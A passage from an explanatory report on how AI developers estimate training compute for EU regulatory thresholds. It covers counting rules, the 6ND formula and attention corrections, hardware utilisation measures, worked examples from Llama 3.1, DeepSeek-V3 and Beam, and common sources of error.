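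| SmolLM3, before post-training | GPU-hours | 63% | 1.6 |

The ratio depends heavily on how new the work is. Moshi's underlying language model followed a fairly standard design, while its main model took a new approach to speech. The exclusion therefore lowers the totals of developers that try something new more than those of developers that use established methods.

Older estimates were lower. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run, with a median of 2.2. Its evidence included the smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which together took 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, about 14% as much as the largest version.

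#### From dollars to FLOP

None of the ratios in the table is a ratio of FLOP. Denain and Wu warn that experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, because chips sit idle between jobs and while engineers debug. A dollar spent on experiments therefore usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run.

If a developer spends 10% of its compute budget on final runs and its experiments achieve half the utilisation of those runs, total development, including the final runs, would take roughly 5.5 times as many FLOP as the final runs alone. If the experiments achieve a quarter of the utilisation, it would take about 3.3 times as many. Both utilisation figures are assumptions, but they suggest that a tenfold ratio in spending could be a three- to sixfold ratio in FLOP.

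The EU rule would include some of the difference, because the company totals cover compute used to generate synthetic data, which a provider must count if the data is private and goes into the model. The totals also cover several released models, so the ratio for any one model could be quite different.

A regulator that counts only final training runs can see compute fall while the total used for development rises. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

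### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost $5.576 million. It multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so the figure estimates the value of the computing, not what DeepSeek paid. Pre-training used almost all of those hours. Training the model to handle longer texts used 119,000, and post-training used 5,000.

The report states that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", so it is a misreading to quote $5.6 million as the cost of developing V3. But the statement does not mention the cost of training R1, the teacher model whose omission Casper and colleagues criticise.

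DeepSeek has not given a figure for the excluded research. If its spending followed the pattern of MiniMax or OpenAI, compute for the whole project would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million at the same rental price. V3's final run used about a third of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a full count would cross the threshold if the whole project used slightly more than three times as much compute as the final run. That is plausible, but the published ablations add only 11%, and the European Commission's rule does not require DeepSeek to count them.

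### Borderline cases

#### A run rolled back to an earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. If training becomes unstable, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, change something and continue from there. This discards the updates made since that checkpoint, so the Forum's rule on discarded versions excludes the compute used for them. Erben and colleagues' test also excludes it, because the test refers to the parameters of the final deployed model.

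The European Commission does not mention rollbacks, but the better reading of its annex is probably that the lost training steps do not count. The annex counts compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", and although the lost steps did update parameters, the developer then undid those updates. If a broken chip caused the rollback, the lost compute did not help the model at all. If a bad batch of data caused it, the compute helped only by teaching the engineers to avoid that data.

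Counting steps discarded in a rollback can push a model over the threshold. A run whose surviving steps took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP is below 10^25, but adding 8 × 10^23 FLOP of discarded steps brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25. The issue did not arise for DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek did not roll the run back.

#### A branch later averaged into the final weights

Under the European Commission's rule on combined weights, an abandoned branch counts toward a model's training compute if the developer later merges it into the model. Suppose a developer copies a model partway through training, trains the copy separately with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and shelves it. Months later, the developer averages the copy's weights into the main model, which has taken 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The total becomes 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, with the shared early training counted once.

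Erben and colleagues reach the same total. The Forum does not address averaging without further training. Developers need to keep compute records for abandoned branches, since these can later be added back to the count.

#### An experiment that becomes the starting point

Developers sometimes begin a test, like the result and keep training the same model. The compute for the test then counts under the European Commission's rule on reused weights, even if the developer called it an experiment. The Forum's exclusion does not apply, because the developer did not discard the version.

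It is less clear what to count when a developer copies only a few layers from an old experiment into a new model. The Commission's text has no provision for counting a share, so a literal reading includes all the compute used to train the copied weights. If those layers were trained jointly with others, there may be no sensible way to separate their share.

#### A small model trained to filter data

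Developers often train a small model to score web pages and remove the poor ones. The compute used to train this filter seems to fall under the European Commission's exclusion for auxiliary models, although the annex names only value functions and reward models as examples. The annex does not mention the compute used to run the filter. Running it improves the main model through its training data, not only through what people learn from the results, so the general rule appears to include that compute. Erben and colleagues exclude data preprocessing. Casper and colleagues would count the compute used for filtering, except where the developer filters only to reduce risks to society, for example by removing child sexual abuse material.

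The size of the filter determines whether this matters. Running a filter with 100 million parameters over 100 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of the EU threshold. Using a 7-billion-parameter language model instead takes 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 14% of the threshold. If that model also rewrites the pages it keeps, the rule on synthetic data applies to its output.

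## Estimating from the model's design and training data

Once a developer knows which computation to include, it has to estimate the amount. An architecture-based estimate mainly requires the model's size and the number of tokens it processes in training. The developer knows the size exactly and plans the number of tokens in advance, so it can work out the total compute before training starts.

Outside researchers also favour this method. Epoch AI explains in *Estimation* how it compiles its database of AI models. It prefers this method whenever there is enough information, because a hardware-based estimate usually requires guessing the utilisation. *Please Report Your Compute* (Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu, 2023) also describes this method as generally more accurate, but the hardware method as easier for complex designs.

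The standard formula estimates training compute as 6ND, which is six operations per active parameter (N) per training token (D). It comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which studied how language models improve with size, data and compute. The European Commission cites that paper and gives the same formula for some large, dense transformer language models. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, and the transformer is the design behind almost all current language models.

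### Where the six comes from

Most of a transformer's parameters are in large grids called matrices. Each token enters a layer as a list of numbers. To produce one output number, the layer multiplies each input number by a different parameter and adds up the results. Each parameter is therefore used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass of a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token.

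Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the backward pass makes two calculations in each layer. The first finds how much each parameter contributed to the error. The second finds how much each of the layer's inputs contributed, which the previous layer needs for its own calculation. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so together they take 4N per token. Adding the forward pass's 2N gives 6N per token, and multiplying by the number of tokens gives 6ND.

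For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters. For each token, the layer takes 2 million operations in the forward pass and 4 million in the backward pass.

Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition as one instruction, and some tools for measuring a model's operations count the pair as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two, to match how manufacturers state a chip's peak speed. A developer that reports the lower count without doubling it will report half the true figure. Epoch AI also found that these tools can skip some operations, so their output is worth checking against 6ND.

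### Counting the tokens

D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, which can be much larger than the number in the dataset. Kaplan and colleagues had a dataset of about 23 billion tokens. Their standard training run had 250,000 steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens. The model therefore went through the dataset between five and six times, and each pass (an epoch) took as much computation as the first.

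One of the European Commission's reference models, Model G, is an extreme case. It has 2.6 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on a dataset of 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. The Commission puts its training compute at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, above the lower EU threshold. Using the 61 billion tokens in the dataset instead of the 10 trillion processed in training would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1% of the threshold.

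The training log is the most reliable source for D, because multiplying the number of steps by the tokens per step counts every repeat. It also counts text that the model processes without learning to predict it. For example, developers often compute the fine-tuning loss only on the answer, but the prompt still goes through the forward and backward passes. If the developer rolled the run back, the log also includes the discarded steps, which the developer can subtract where the counting rule allows.

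### What the formula leaves out

#### Embeddings

A language model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The length of each list is the model's width. The lookup takes no arithmetic, but predicting the next token does, because the model compares its final result with every token in the vocabulary.

Kaplan and colleagues leave both steps out of their estimate. They exclude the table from N because doing so made their results more regular. Researchers still use this convention, for example in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025). The European Commission's formula instead uses the total number of parameters.

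Whether the embedding table is counted hardly matters for a large model. With a width of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the table has 2.1 billion parameters, or 0.5% of a 405-billion-parameter model. With the same vocabulary and a width of 2,048, it has 262 million, more than a quarter of a one-billion-parameter model. A developer near the threshold of 10^23 FLOP could therefore lower its compute estimate noticeably by leaving the table out.

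The total is the better choice if the model uses a single table for both steps, as many small models do. If it has a separate table for each, the total overstates the computation, because using the input table involves no arithmetic.

#### Small operations

Layers also rescale their numbers (normalisation), add constants and apply simple functions. These steps take a few operations for each number in a token's list, whereas multiplying by the matrix in a layer with 16,384 inputs takes about 33,000 operations for each output number. Erben and colleagues would therefore let developers omit the smaller steps.

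Updating the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but the training software does it once per batch, not once per token. The technical notes *Llama 3.1* list batches of 16 million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. At six operations per parameter per token, such a batch takes about 100 million operations per parameter, so even 20 more for the update would be negligible.

#### Attention

Attention is the only omission that can become large. In this step, the model draws on earlier tokens to interpret the current one. Each layer calculates a relevance score for every earlier token, then sums information from those tokens, weighted by their scores. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per unit of width, so each earlier token requires four operations per unit of width in each layer.

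Attention relates each token to the tokens before it, which on average make up half the text. In the forward pass, attention therefore takes about 2 × context length × width operations per token in each layer. The formula omits these operations because they multiply values computed from the tokens by each other, not by parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues give the full forward pass as:

2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

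In a transformer with the usual proportions, N is about 12 × layers × width². Dividing the second term by the first gives the share that attention adds:

context length ÷ (12 × width)

The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass for both terms, so the ratio also holds for training. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used a context of 1,024 tokens, at which attention adds about 5% to the parameters' operations in a model with a width of 1,600. They left attention out because their models' widths were far greater than a twelfth of the context length. When the width equals a twelfth of the context length, attention takes as many operations as all the parameters do.

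Developers also differ over whether to count only half the context. NVIDIA's formula for measuring the speed of Llama 3.1 405B has an attention term twice as large, apparently because it includes the scores between each token and later tokens, which the model does not use. Simple software calculates those scores and discards them, while efficient software skips most of them. The European Commission asks for the operations performed, so in principle the right figure depends on the software used.

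### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is a useful test because the company published the details. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a dense transformer with 405 billion parameters that can handle up to 128,000 tokens at once. Meta pre-trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the higher EU threshold.

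To include attention in the estimate, a developer needs the model's width and number of layers, which ApX, a reference site for AI models, lists as 16,384 and 126. Multiplying 12 × 126 × 16,384² gives 406 billion, so the approximation for N and the ratio derived from it both fit this model almost exactly. Attention adds about 4% to the estimate at a context of 8,192 tokens and about 67% at 131,072.

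According to Erben and colleagues, about 5% of the training used texts of roughly 131,000 tokens and the rest used texts of about 8,000. Weighting the additions for the two lengths by these shares gives an average addition of 7.3% and a total of 4.07 × 10^25 FLOP. Their detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. They conclude that 6ND works remarkably well and recommend it for each training phase in most cases. Counting attention NVIDIA's way would give about 4.3 × 10^25.

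The estimate is accurate here because most of the training texts were short. If Meta had used the longest context throughout, attention would have brought the total to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues advise using a more detailed formula if training comes to rely mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. That cut-off is reasonable for a model as wide as Llama but far too high for narrower ones. At a width of 4,096, attention doubles the count at about 49,000 tokens.

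### Footnote 13 of the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission limits the formula to "large" models. Its definition, in footnote 13, requires a dense transformer to have far more parameters than a twelfth of its context length in tokens. The Commission concludes that the attention term is then negligible.

This is almost certainly a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues compare the context length with the model's width, but the footnote compares it with the number of parameters. For a context of 131,072 tokens, the footnote's threshold is about 11,000 parameters, which every modern language model far exceeds. A model with a billion parameters would meet the condition even with a context of a billion tokens.

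The mistake matters most for small models. A model with 24 layers and a width of 2,048 has about 1.2 billion parameters, which is 100,000 times the footnote's comparison figure for a context of 131,072 tokens. But attention adds 533% to 6ND at that length, and 33% even at 8,192 tokens.

Suppose the developer trains this model on 10 trillion tokens, with the same mixture of short and long texts as Llama. The formula gives 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold of 10^23 for a general-purpose model. Attention adds 58%, which brings the total to about 1.15 × 10^23, above the threshold.

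A provider should therefore apply the test in the original paper. The European Commission also expects an estimate to be, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Attention alone exceeds that margin when the context is more than 3.6 times the model's width, which is about 59,000 tokens for a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B and 7,400 for the small model. The footnote might help a provider show that its mistake was honest, but a provider that knows its attention term is large can hardly call 6ND its best judgement.

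The wording comes from the text of 18 July 2025, which the European Commission approved as a draft. The Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* mentions no later amendment. A provider that wants to rely on the footnote should still check it in the official language versions on the Commission's site.

### Stages that need a different formula

The factor of six in 6ND applies when every active parameter goes through a full forward and backward pass. Several common stages of training don't meet this condition, so a developer has to count their compute separately and add the results.

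#### Generated text

Generating text takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters in the model that writes it. The model also has to process the prompt, which takes about 2N operations per prompt token. Rewriting a 1,000-token web page as another 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 4N operations per output token. A developer that generates many answers to one prompt can often process the prompt once and reuse the result.

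#### Rollouts

In reinforcement learning, a single token of text can go through several models. Suppose the developer uses a reward model and a fixed reference copy that are both the same size as the model in training. If it trains once on every rollout, each token takes:

- 2N operations to generate
- 2N for the reward model to score
- 2N for the reference copy to process
- 6N for training

The total is 12N per training token, twice what the formula gives. If the developer scores all the rollouts but keeps only a quarter, it generates and scores four tokens for each one it trains on. The total is then 24N per training token, made up of 8N for generation, 8N for scoring, 2N for the reference copy and 6N for training. If a program rather than a reward model checks the answers, the total falls to 16N.

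Developers often train on the same rollouts more than once, and each repeat adds another 6N FLOP per token. The attention correction also applies, and it can be large because rollouts with long reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens. At 32,768 tokens, attention adds 17% for a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B and 67% for a model with a width of 4,096.

#### Frozen parameters

Developers often freeze most of a model and train a small set of added parameters. The frozen parameters still take part in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the software has to trace the error back through them to reach the trained ones, but it does not have to calculate how to change them, so each frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six.

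Erben and colleagues express this as two operations per "active" parameter plus four per parameter, active or not, with the sum multiplied by the number of tokens. They use "active" for the parameters being trained, not in the mixture-of-experts sense of the parameters that process a given token.

If a developer adds a billion trainable parameters to a frozen model with 405 billion parameters and trains only the new ones on 100 billion tokens, the training compute is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Applying 6ND to the trainable parameters alone would give 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is about 270 times too low. This would be a serious error under the European rule, because the developer could not calculate the updates without running the frozen part of the model.

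The count also depends on where the frozen parameters are. If they all come before the first trained layer, the backward pass can stop before reaching them, and each takes only two operations. A developer that trains only the last few layers of a model can therefore count two operations for each parameter in the earlier layers.

#### Images and audio

Many models that process images cut them into small patches and treat each patch as a token. The formula still applies, with the patches counted in D. Audio is similar. If a model converts speech into 50 tokens a second, an hour of speech is 180,000 tokens, regardless of how many words the speaker uses.

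The formula fails for convolutional networks, an older design still common in image processing, because they apply the same parameters at many positions in an image. Epoch AI suggests counting two operations per connection instead of two per parameter. In its example, a layer applies 16 filters to a 400 × 400 image with five channels. Each filter covers a 5 × 5 square and moves two pixels at a time. The layer has 2,000 parameters but uses each of them at 40,000 positions, so one forward pass takes 160 million operations.

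Epoch AI's worked example gives about 10^12 operations for the same layer, 6,400 times as many. The formula in its earlier table is right, but the example squares the height and width of the image instead of the size of the filter. The table in Epoch AI's newer guide has the same mistake, so a developer who copies that line will get the wrong count.

Models that combine text and images need a separate count for each part. The notes in *Llama 3.1* describe a version of Llama with image recognition that has three parts: the 405-billion-parameter language model, an image encoder with 0.63 billion and about 100 billion in adapters that connect the two. Suppose the developer freezes the language model and trains the rest on a trillion text tokens and 10 trillion image patches:

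- The frozen language model takes four operations per parameter per text token, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.
- The adapters take six, or 6 × 10^23, if they process the same text tokens.
- The encoder takes six per image patch, or 4 × 10^22.

The total is about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the frozen part accounts for most of it. Under the European Commission's rule on reused weights, the developer must also add the compute used to produce the original language model.

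Some designs are too unusual for a simple formula. For Model B, an image generator with a billion parameters, the European Commission estimated training compute from chip-hours instead.

### A calculation in stages

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192. The developer pre-trains the model on 19 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192, then trains it on 0.6 trillion tokens in sequences of 131,072 so that it can handle long documents. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 4 trillion tokens in rollouts of 32,768. A program scores the rollouts, and the developer trains the model once on the best trillion tokens.

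| Stage | Operations per parameter per token | Tokens | FLOP before attention | Attention adds | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 19 trillion | 7.98 × 10^24 | 8% | 8.65 × 10^24 |
| Long-context training | 6 | 0.6 trillion | 0.25 × 10^24 | 133% | 0.59 × 10^24 |
| Generating rollouts | 2 | 4 trillion | 0.56 × 10^24 | 33% | 0.75 × 10^24 |
| Training on rollouts | 6 | 1 trillion | 0.42 × 10^24 | 33% | 0.56 × 10^24 |
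| All stages | | | 9.21 × 10^24 | 14% | 10.54 × 10^24 |

The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the higher EU threshold. Leaving out either attention or rollout generation would put it below the threshold. If the developer applied 6ND to all 20.6 trillion training tokens, it would get 8.65 × 10^24 FLOP. The full count is 22% higher, which is less than the 30% margin of error the European Commission allows.

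## Estimating from hardware use

A hardware-based estimate starts from the chips. The developer multiplies the time they ran by their top speed, then scales the result down, because chips never sustain that speed in training. The European Commission gives the formula as:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips (not the number of parameters, as in 6ND), and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak that the chips achieved.

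### Where the inputs come from

A cluster's scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, logs which chips each job had and for how long. Cloud invoices give total chip-hours (N × L), but they usually cover every chip the developer reserved, including idle ones. The manufacturer's data sheet lists the chip's peak speed. Utilisation comes from measuring how fast the training run processes data.

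Large developers track all of this because chips are expensive, but their methods differ. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that there is no accounting standard for compute and that records can differ even between divisions of one company. Erben and colleagues want developers to keep utilisation logs for the whole of training. They would let regulators accept averages, since a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes and reading every chip's log would be impractical.

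The European Commission tells developers that used two types of chip to average the chips' peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. That works if both types ran for the same time at similar utilisation. Otherwise, it is safer to estimate each type separately and add the results.

### Model B

The European Commission demonstrates the formula on Model B, the image generator among its reference models. Its developer reported 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%:

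200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

This is just above the lower EU threshold of 10^23, but only because we assumed 50% utilisation. Below about 46%, Model B falls under the threshold. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical for large training runs, which gives a range of 6.5 × 10^22 to 1.08 × 10^23. The chip-hours and peak speed are known fairly exactly, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from U.

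A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by setting U to 100%. The Frontier Model Forum accepts chip-days multiplied by peak speed as a rough first method, which gives an upper bound. For example, 512 H100 chips running for 30 days cannot perform more than 1.3 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. A developer with no other compute to count would know that it was far below 10^25 without measuring U.

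### Three measures called utilisation

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations the model requires. Training software calculates it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, then dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes language models for Turkish law, reports that 400 H100s processed 7.35 million tokens per second while training a model with 1.7 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 7.5 × 10^16 FLOP per second. The chips' combined peak is 3.96 × 10^17, so the MFU is about 19%, close to the paper's own median of 20% to 21%.

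Hardware FLOP utilisation counts every operation the chips perform, including recomputation. It is therefore at least as high as MFU.

The "GPU utilisation" in monitoring tools is the share of time that a chip was running any program. A chip that spends most of a second waiting for data from its own memory still counts as busy. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that this figure can stay high while MFU drops.

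Suppose an H100 with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second performs 396 trillion useful operations and 132 trillion repeated ones each second. Its MFU is 40% and its hardware FLOP utilisation is 53%, while the monitoring tool may show nearly 100%. Using the monitoring figure would make the compute estimate about 2.5 times too high.

This mistake is easy to make because the European Commission's annex defines U as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without specifying which measure to use. MFU fits best, since the annex lets providers leave out recomputation.

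#### Measured MFU and its weakness

Using MFU makes the calculation partly circular. The software derives MFU from the model's design, so multiplying it by chip-hours and peak speed cancels both out and leaves tokens multiplied by operations per token. This product is the architecture-based estimate, including any mistakes in it.

Such mistakes can be large. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) examined training jobs on NVIDIA's own clusters. One job on 288 chips reported an MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the most efficient in the fleet, but counters built into the chips showed 26%. The software's formula had not been updated for the model's unusual design, and a compute estimate based on the reported MFU would have been about twice the true figure.

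Pedersen and colleagues estimate MFU from the counters by multiplying the share of clock cycles in which a chip's matrix units are working by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. They include clock speed because data sheets list performance at the maximum speed, and a hot or power-limited chip runs slower. The method needs no information about the model. In controlled tests it predicted MFU to within two percentage points, after a correction for padding (chips process matrices in fixed-size blocks and fill any gaps with zeros). Across 608 real training jobs, the correlation with reported MFU was 0.78, which is good but allows large differences on individual jobs. Some of those differences came from errors in the reported MFU.

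### Recomputation

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often keep only some and recalculate the rest. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes a version in which the software runs the forward pass a second time just before the backward pass.

Full recomputation adds 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, which raises the total from 6ND to 8ND, an increase of one third. This effect appears in one of the jobs that Pedersen and colleagues studied, where the reported MFU was 26% and the counters measured 34%.

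Many developers repeat only the steps that use a lot of memory but little arithmetic, mainly in attention. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) estimates the extra work as the context length divided by six times the model's width. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 8% at a context of 8,192 tokens.

Like the European Commission, the Frontier Model Forum excludes recomputation because the repeated operations recreate information the developer could have stored and do not make the model more capable. This is one of the least controversial exclusions. Without it, two developers could train identical models and report totals a third apart because one had chips with less memory.

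A developer that relies on hardware counters has to subtract the recomputed operations from the total. If a run requires 8 × 10^24 FLOP and repeats the whole forward pass, the counters will show about 1.07 × 10^25, which is over the higher EU threshold. Multiplying the counter total by three quarters gives the right figure.

### What large training runs achieve

Published MFU figures vary by more than a factor of two. Meta reported 38% to 43% for pre-training Llama 3.1 405B. Reflection AI, a US developer of open models, reported 21% for pre-training its Beam model when the run was going smoothly, and an average of 18% including the slow periods after restarts (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Pedersen and colleagues found an average of about 20% across a group of large NVIDIA clusters over two weeks, although they describe 35% to 50% as healthy. An outsider who assumes 40% for an unfamiliar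 run could easily be off by a factor of two.

Large runs lose speed because the developer has to split the model and its data across many chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for utilization above 40%. It puts the overhead of communication between chips at 10% to 15% on 64 chips. Splitting a model into four consecutive stages, each on its own chips, adds 15% to 25% idle time because the later stages have to wait for the earlier ones. Scattering a job at random across a 512-chip cluster can also make it two to three times slower.

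None of this changes the number of operations the training requires, so the same model can take two or three times as many chip-hours on a badly arranged cluster. Chip-hours are therefore weak evidence of training compute unless utilisation is also measured.

#### Why rollouts use chips less fully

Utilisation is much lower when a model generates text than during pre-training. In pre-training, the model processes thousands of tokens at once, so the chip uses each parameter it reads from memory in thousands of calculations. In generation, the model produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters again for every token. Generating many answers in parallel raises utilisation, because the chip can use each read for all of them.

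An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes and takes two operations for each answer, so a batch of 32 answers gives the chip 32 operations per byte. The chip can therefore reach at most 32 ÷ 295, or 11%, of its peak speed, however good the software. *Model FLOPs Utilization (MFU)*, an explainer from the AI company ZeroEntropy, describes 8% to 10% as well optimised in this situation, compared with 40% to 60% in training. Larger batches raise the limit, but each answer also needs memory for its earlier tokens, which restricts how many answers fit on a chip.

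Reinforcement learning adds delays of its own. Some rollouts take far longer than others, and a model that is learning to use software has to wait for that software to respond. The chips that update the parameters can run out of finished rollouts to train on.

### Errors and their size

#### Peak speeds that assume sparsity

Recent Nvidia chips can skip calculations when half of a model's parameters are zeros in a fixed pattern. This feature, called sparsity, doubles the theoretical speed. Data sheets often print the doubled figure with only an asterisk to explain it, so the H100 is listed at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic instead of 989. Ordinary training does not use sparsity. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the published peak of a 72-chip rack by 72, and then by two to remove the doubling, which gives 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each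 chip.

Using the doubled peak with an ordinary MFU doubles the estimate. The error disappears if the developer also measured utilisation against the doubled peak, which halves the utilisation. H and U must always refer to the same peak, including the same number format.

#### Idle time, lost work and other jobs

L and U must also refer to the same hours. Many utilisation figures leave out the time when the chips were not training. *Mecellem Models* excludes time spent saving checkpoints and running validation. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, divides by active time only for Google's TPU chips. If a developer multiplies such a figure by all the hours on its invoice, it counts idle time as training time. Conversely, if a developer averages utilisation over the whole reservation and then removes the idle hours from L, it subtracts those hours twice.

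Llama 3.1's training had a hardware failure about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures reduced MFU by only 1%. MFU does not reflect work lost in a rollback, because the chips were running normally when they did that work. If the counting rule excludes discarded steps, the developer has to subtract the hours spent on them.

A chip sometimes runs more than one job. Erben and colleagues warn that monitoring tools cannot divide a chip's utilisation between programs, and that the jobs may use different number formats. They recommend assuming the peak speed of the smallest format, which gives a deliberately high estimate. A developer that wants a precise figure needs to keep jobs on separate chips.

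| Error | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Peak speed that assumes sparsity | 2 times too high |
| Monitoring-tool figure instead of an MFU of 40% | 2.5 times too high |
| Hardware FLOP utilisation instead of MFU, with full recomputation | 33% too high |
| Beam's smooth-running MFU applied to its restarts as well | 17% too high |
| Idle time counted as training, with chips idle for 10% of the hours | 11% too high |
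| Another job included that did a quarter of the work | 33% too high |

All six make the estimate too high. A developer who estimates carelessly from hardware use is therefore more likely to notify unnecessarily than to miss a model that crossed the threshold, unless the developer underestimates utilisation or leaves out some of its chips.

#### One average for unlike stages

The largest error comes from applying pre-training utilisation to reinforcement learning. Reflection AI used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam. If all the chips ran throughout, they could have performed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at their 16-bit peak. Applying the 21% utilisation from pre-training would give 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for this stage, which alone would put Beam over the higher EU threshold.

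Counting tokens suggests a much lower figure. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and generated more than 100 million rollouts. If these averaged 50,000 tokens and Reflection AI trained once on every token, generation and training together would take eight operations per active parameter per token, or about 9 × 10^23 FLOP excluding attention. That is 1.5% of what the chips could have done at peak speed. The 50,000 is a guess, but the average rollout would need to be about 700,000 tokens long to reach the higher figure. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula, so whether Beam appears to be above or below the threshold depends on the utilisation assumed for one stage.

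### A run that changes size

When the number of chips changes during a run, the European Commission tells providers to apply the formula to each period and add the results. Suppose a developer trains a model on 6,000 H100s for 20 days, then adds 4,000 more and continues for another 20 days. Utilisation while training is 40% in the first period and 34% in the second. A network fault stops all work for two days of the second period.

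| Period | Chips | Days of training | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6,000 | 20 | 40% | 4.10 × 10^24 |
| Second | 10,000 | 18 | 34% | 5.23 × 10^24 |
| Total | | | | 9.33 × 10^24 |

The total is below 10^25. Counting the two idle days raises it to 9.91 × 10^24. If the developer also uses the average number of chips (8,000) and the average utilisation (37%) for all 40 days, it gets 1.01 × 10^25 and appears to have crossed the threshold. This averaging overstates the total because it gives the two utilisation figures equal weight, although the larger cluster did more of the computation and had the lower utilisation.

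### What chip records leave out

Chip records cover every kind of training on the developer's own hardware, including methods nobody has written a formula for. AlphaGo Zero's search, for example, would appear in them automatically. But the records do not show what each operation was for. If a counting rule includes rollouts and excludes evaluations, the developer needs scheduler logs that label the two separately, or it must count tokens instead.

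The records also miss computation done on other companies' hardware, such as generating private training data that the developer buys or gets through paid access to another company's model. To add this to its count, the developer needs the number of tokens generated, which the invoice may show, and the model's number of active parameters, which the owners of closed models rarely publish. Generating a trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP with 10 billion active parameters and 8 × 10^23 with 400 billion, or 0.2% to 8% of the higher EU threshold.

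## Mixture-of-experts models and low-precision arithmetic

Two design choices common in large models can make a compute estimate badly wrong. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each token, so an estimate based on its total parameter count can be more than ten times too high. Lower-precision number formats let a chip perform more operations per second, so an estimate that uses the peak speed for the wrong format can be off by a factor of two or four.

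### How a mixture-of-experts model works

Each transformer layer has two main parts. Attention draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token on its own. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few experts for each token.

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three contain experts. In each of those 58 layers, DeepSeek processes a token as follows:

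1. The router multiplies the token's list of 7,168 numbers by a small matrix, which gives a score for each of 256 routed experts.
2. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores, after a small adjustment that steers tokens away from overloaded experts.
3. Those eight process the token, as does one shared expert that handles every token.
4. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to the routed experts with higher scores.

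The other 248 experts perform no operations for that token. Different tokens go to different experts, so training still updates all of them. The model can therefore store information in all 671 billion parameters, but processing a token takes only as much arithmetic as in a dense model with about 37 billion.

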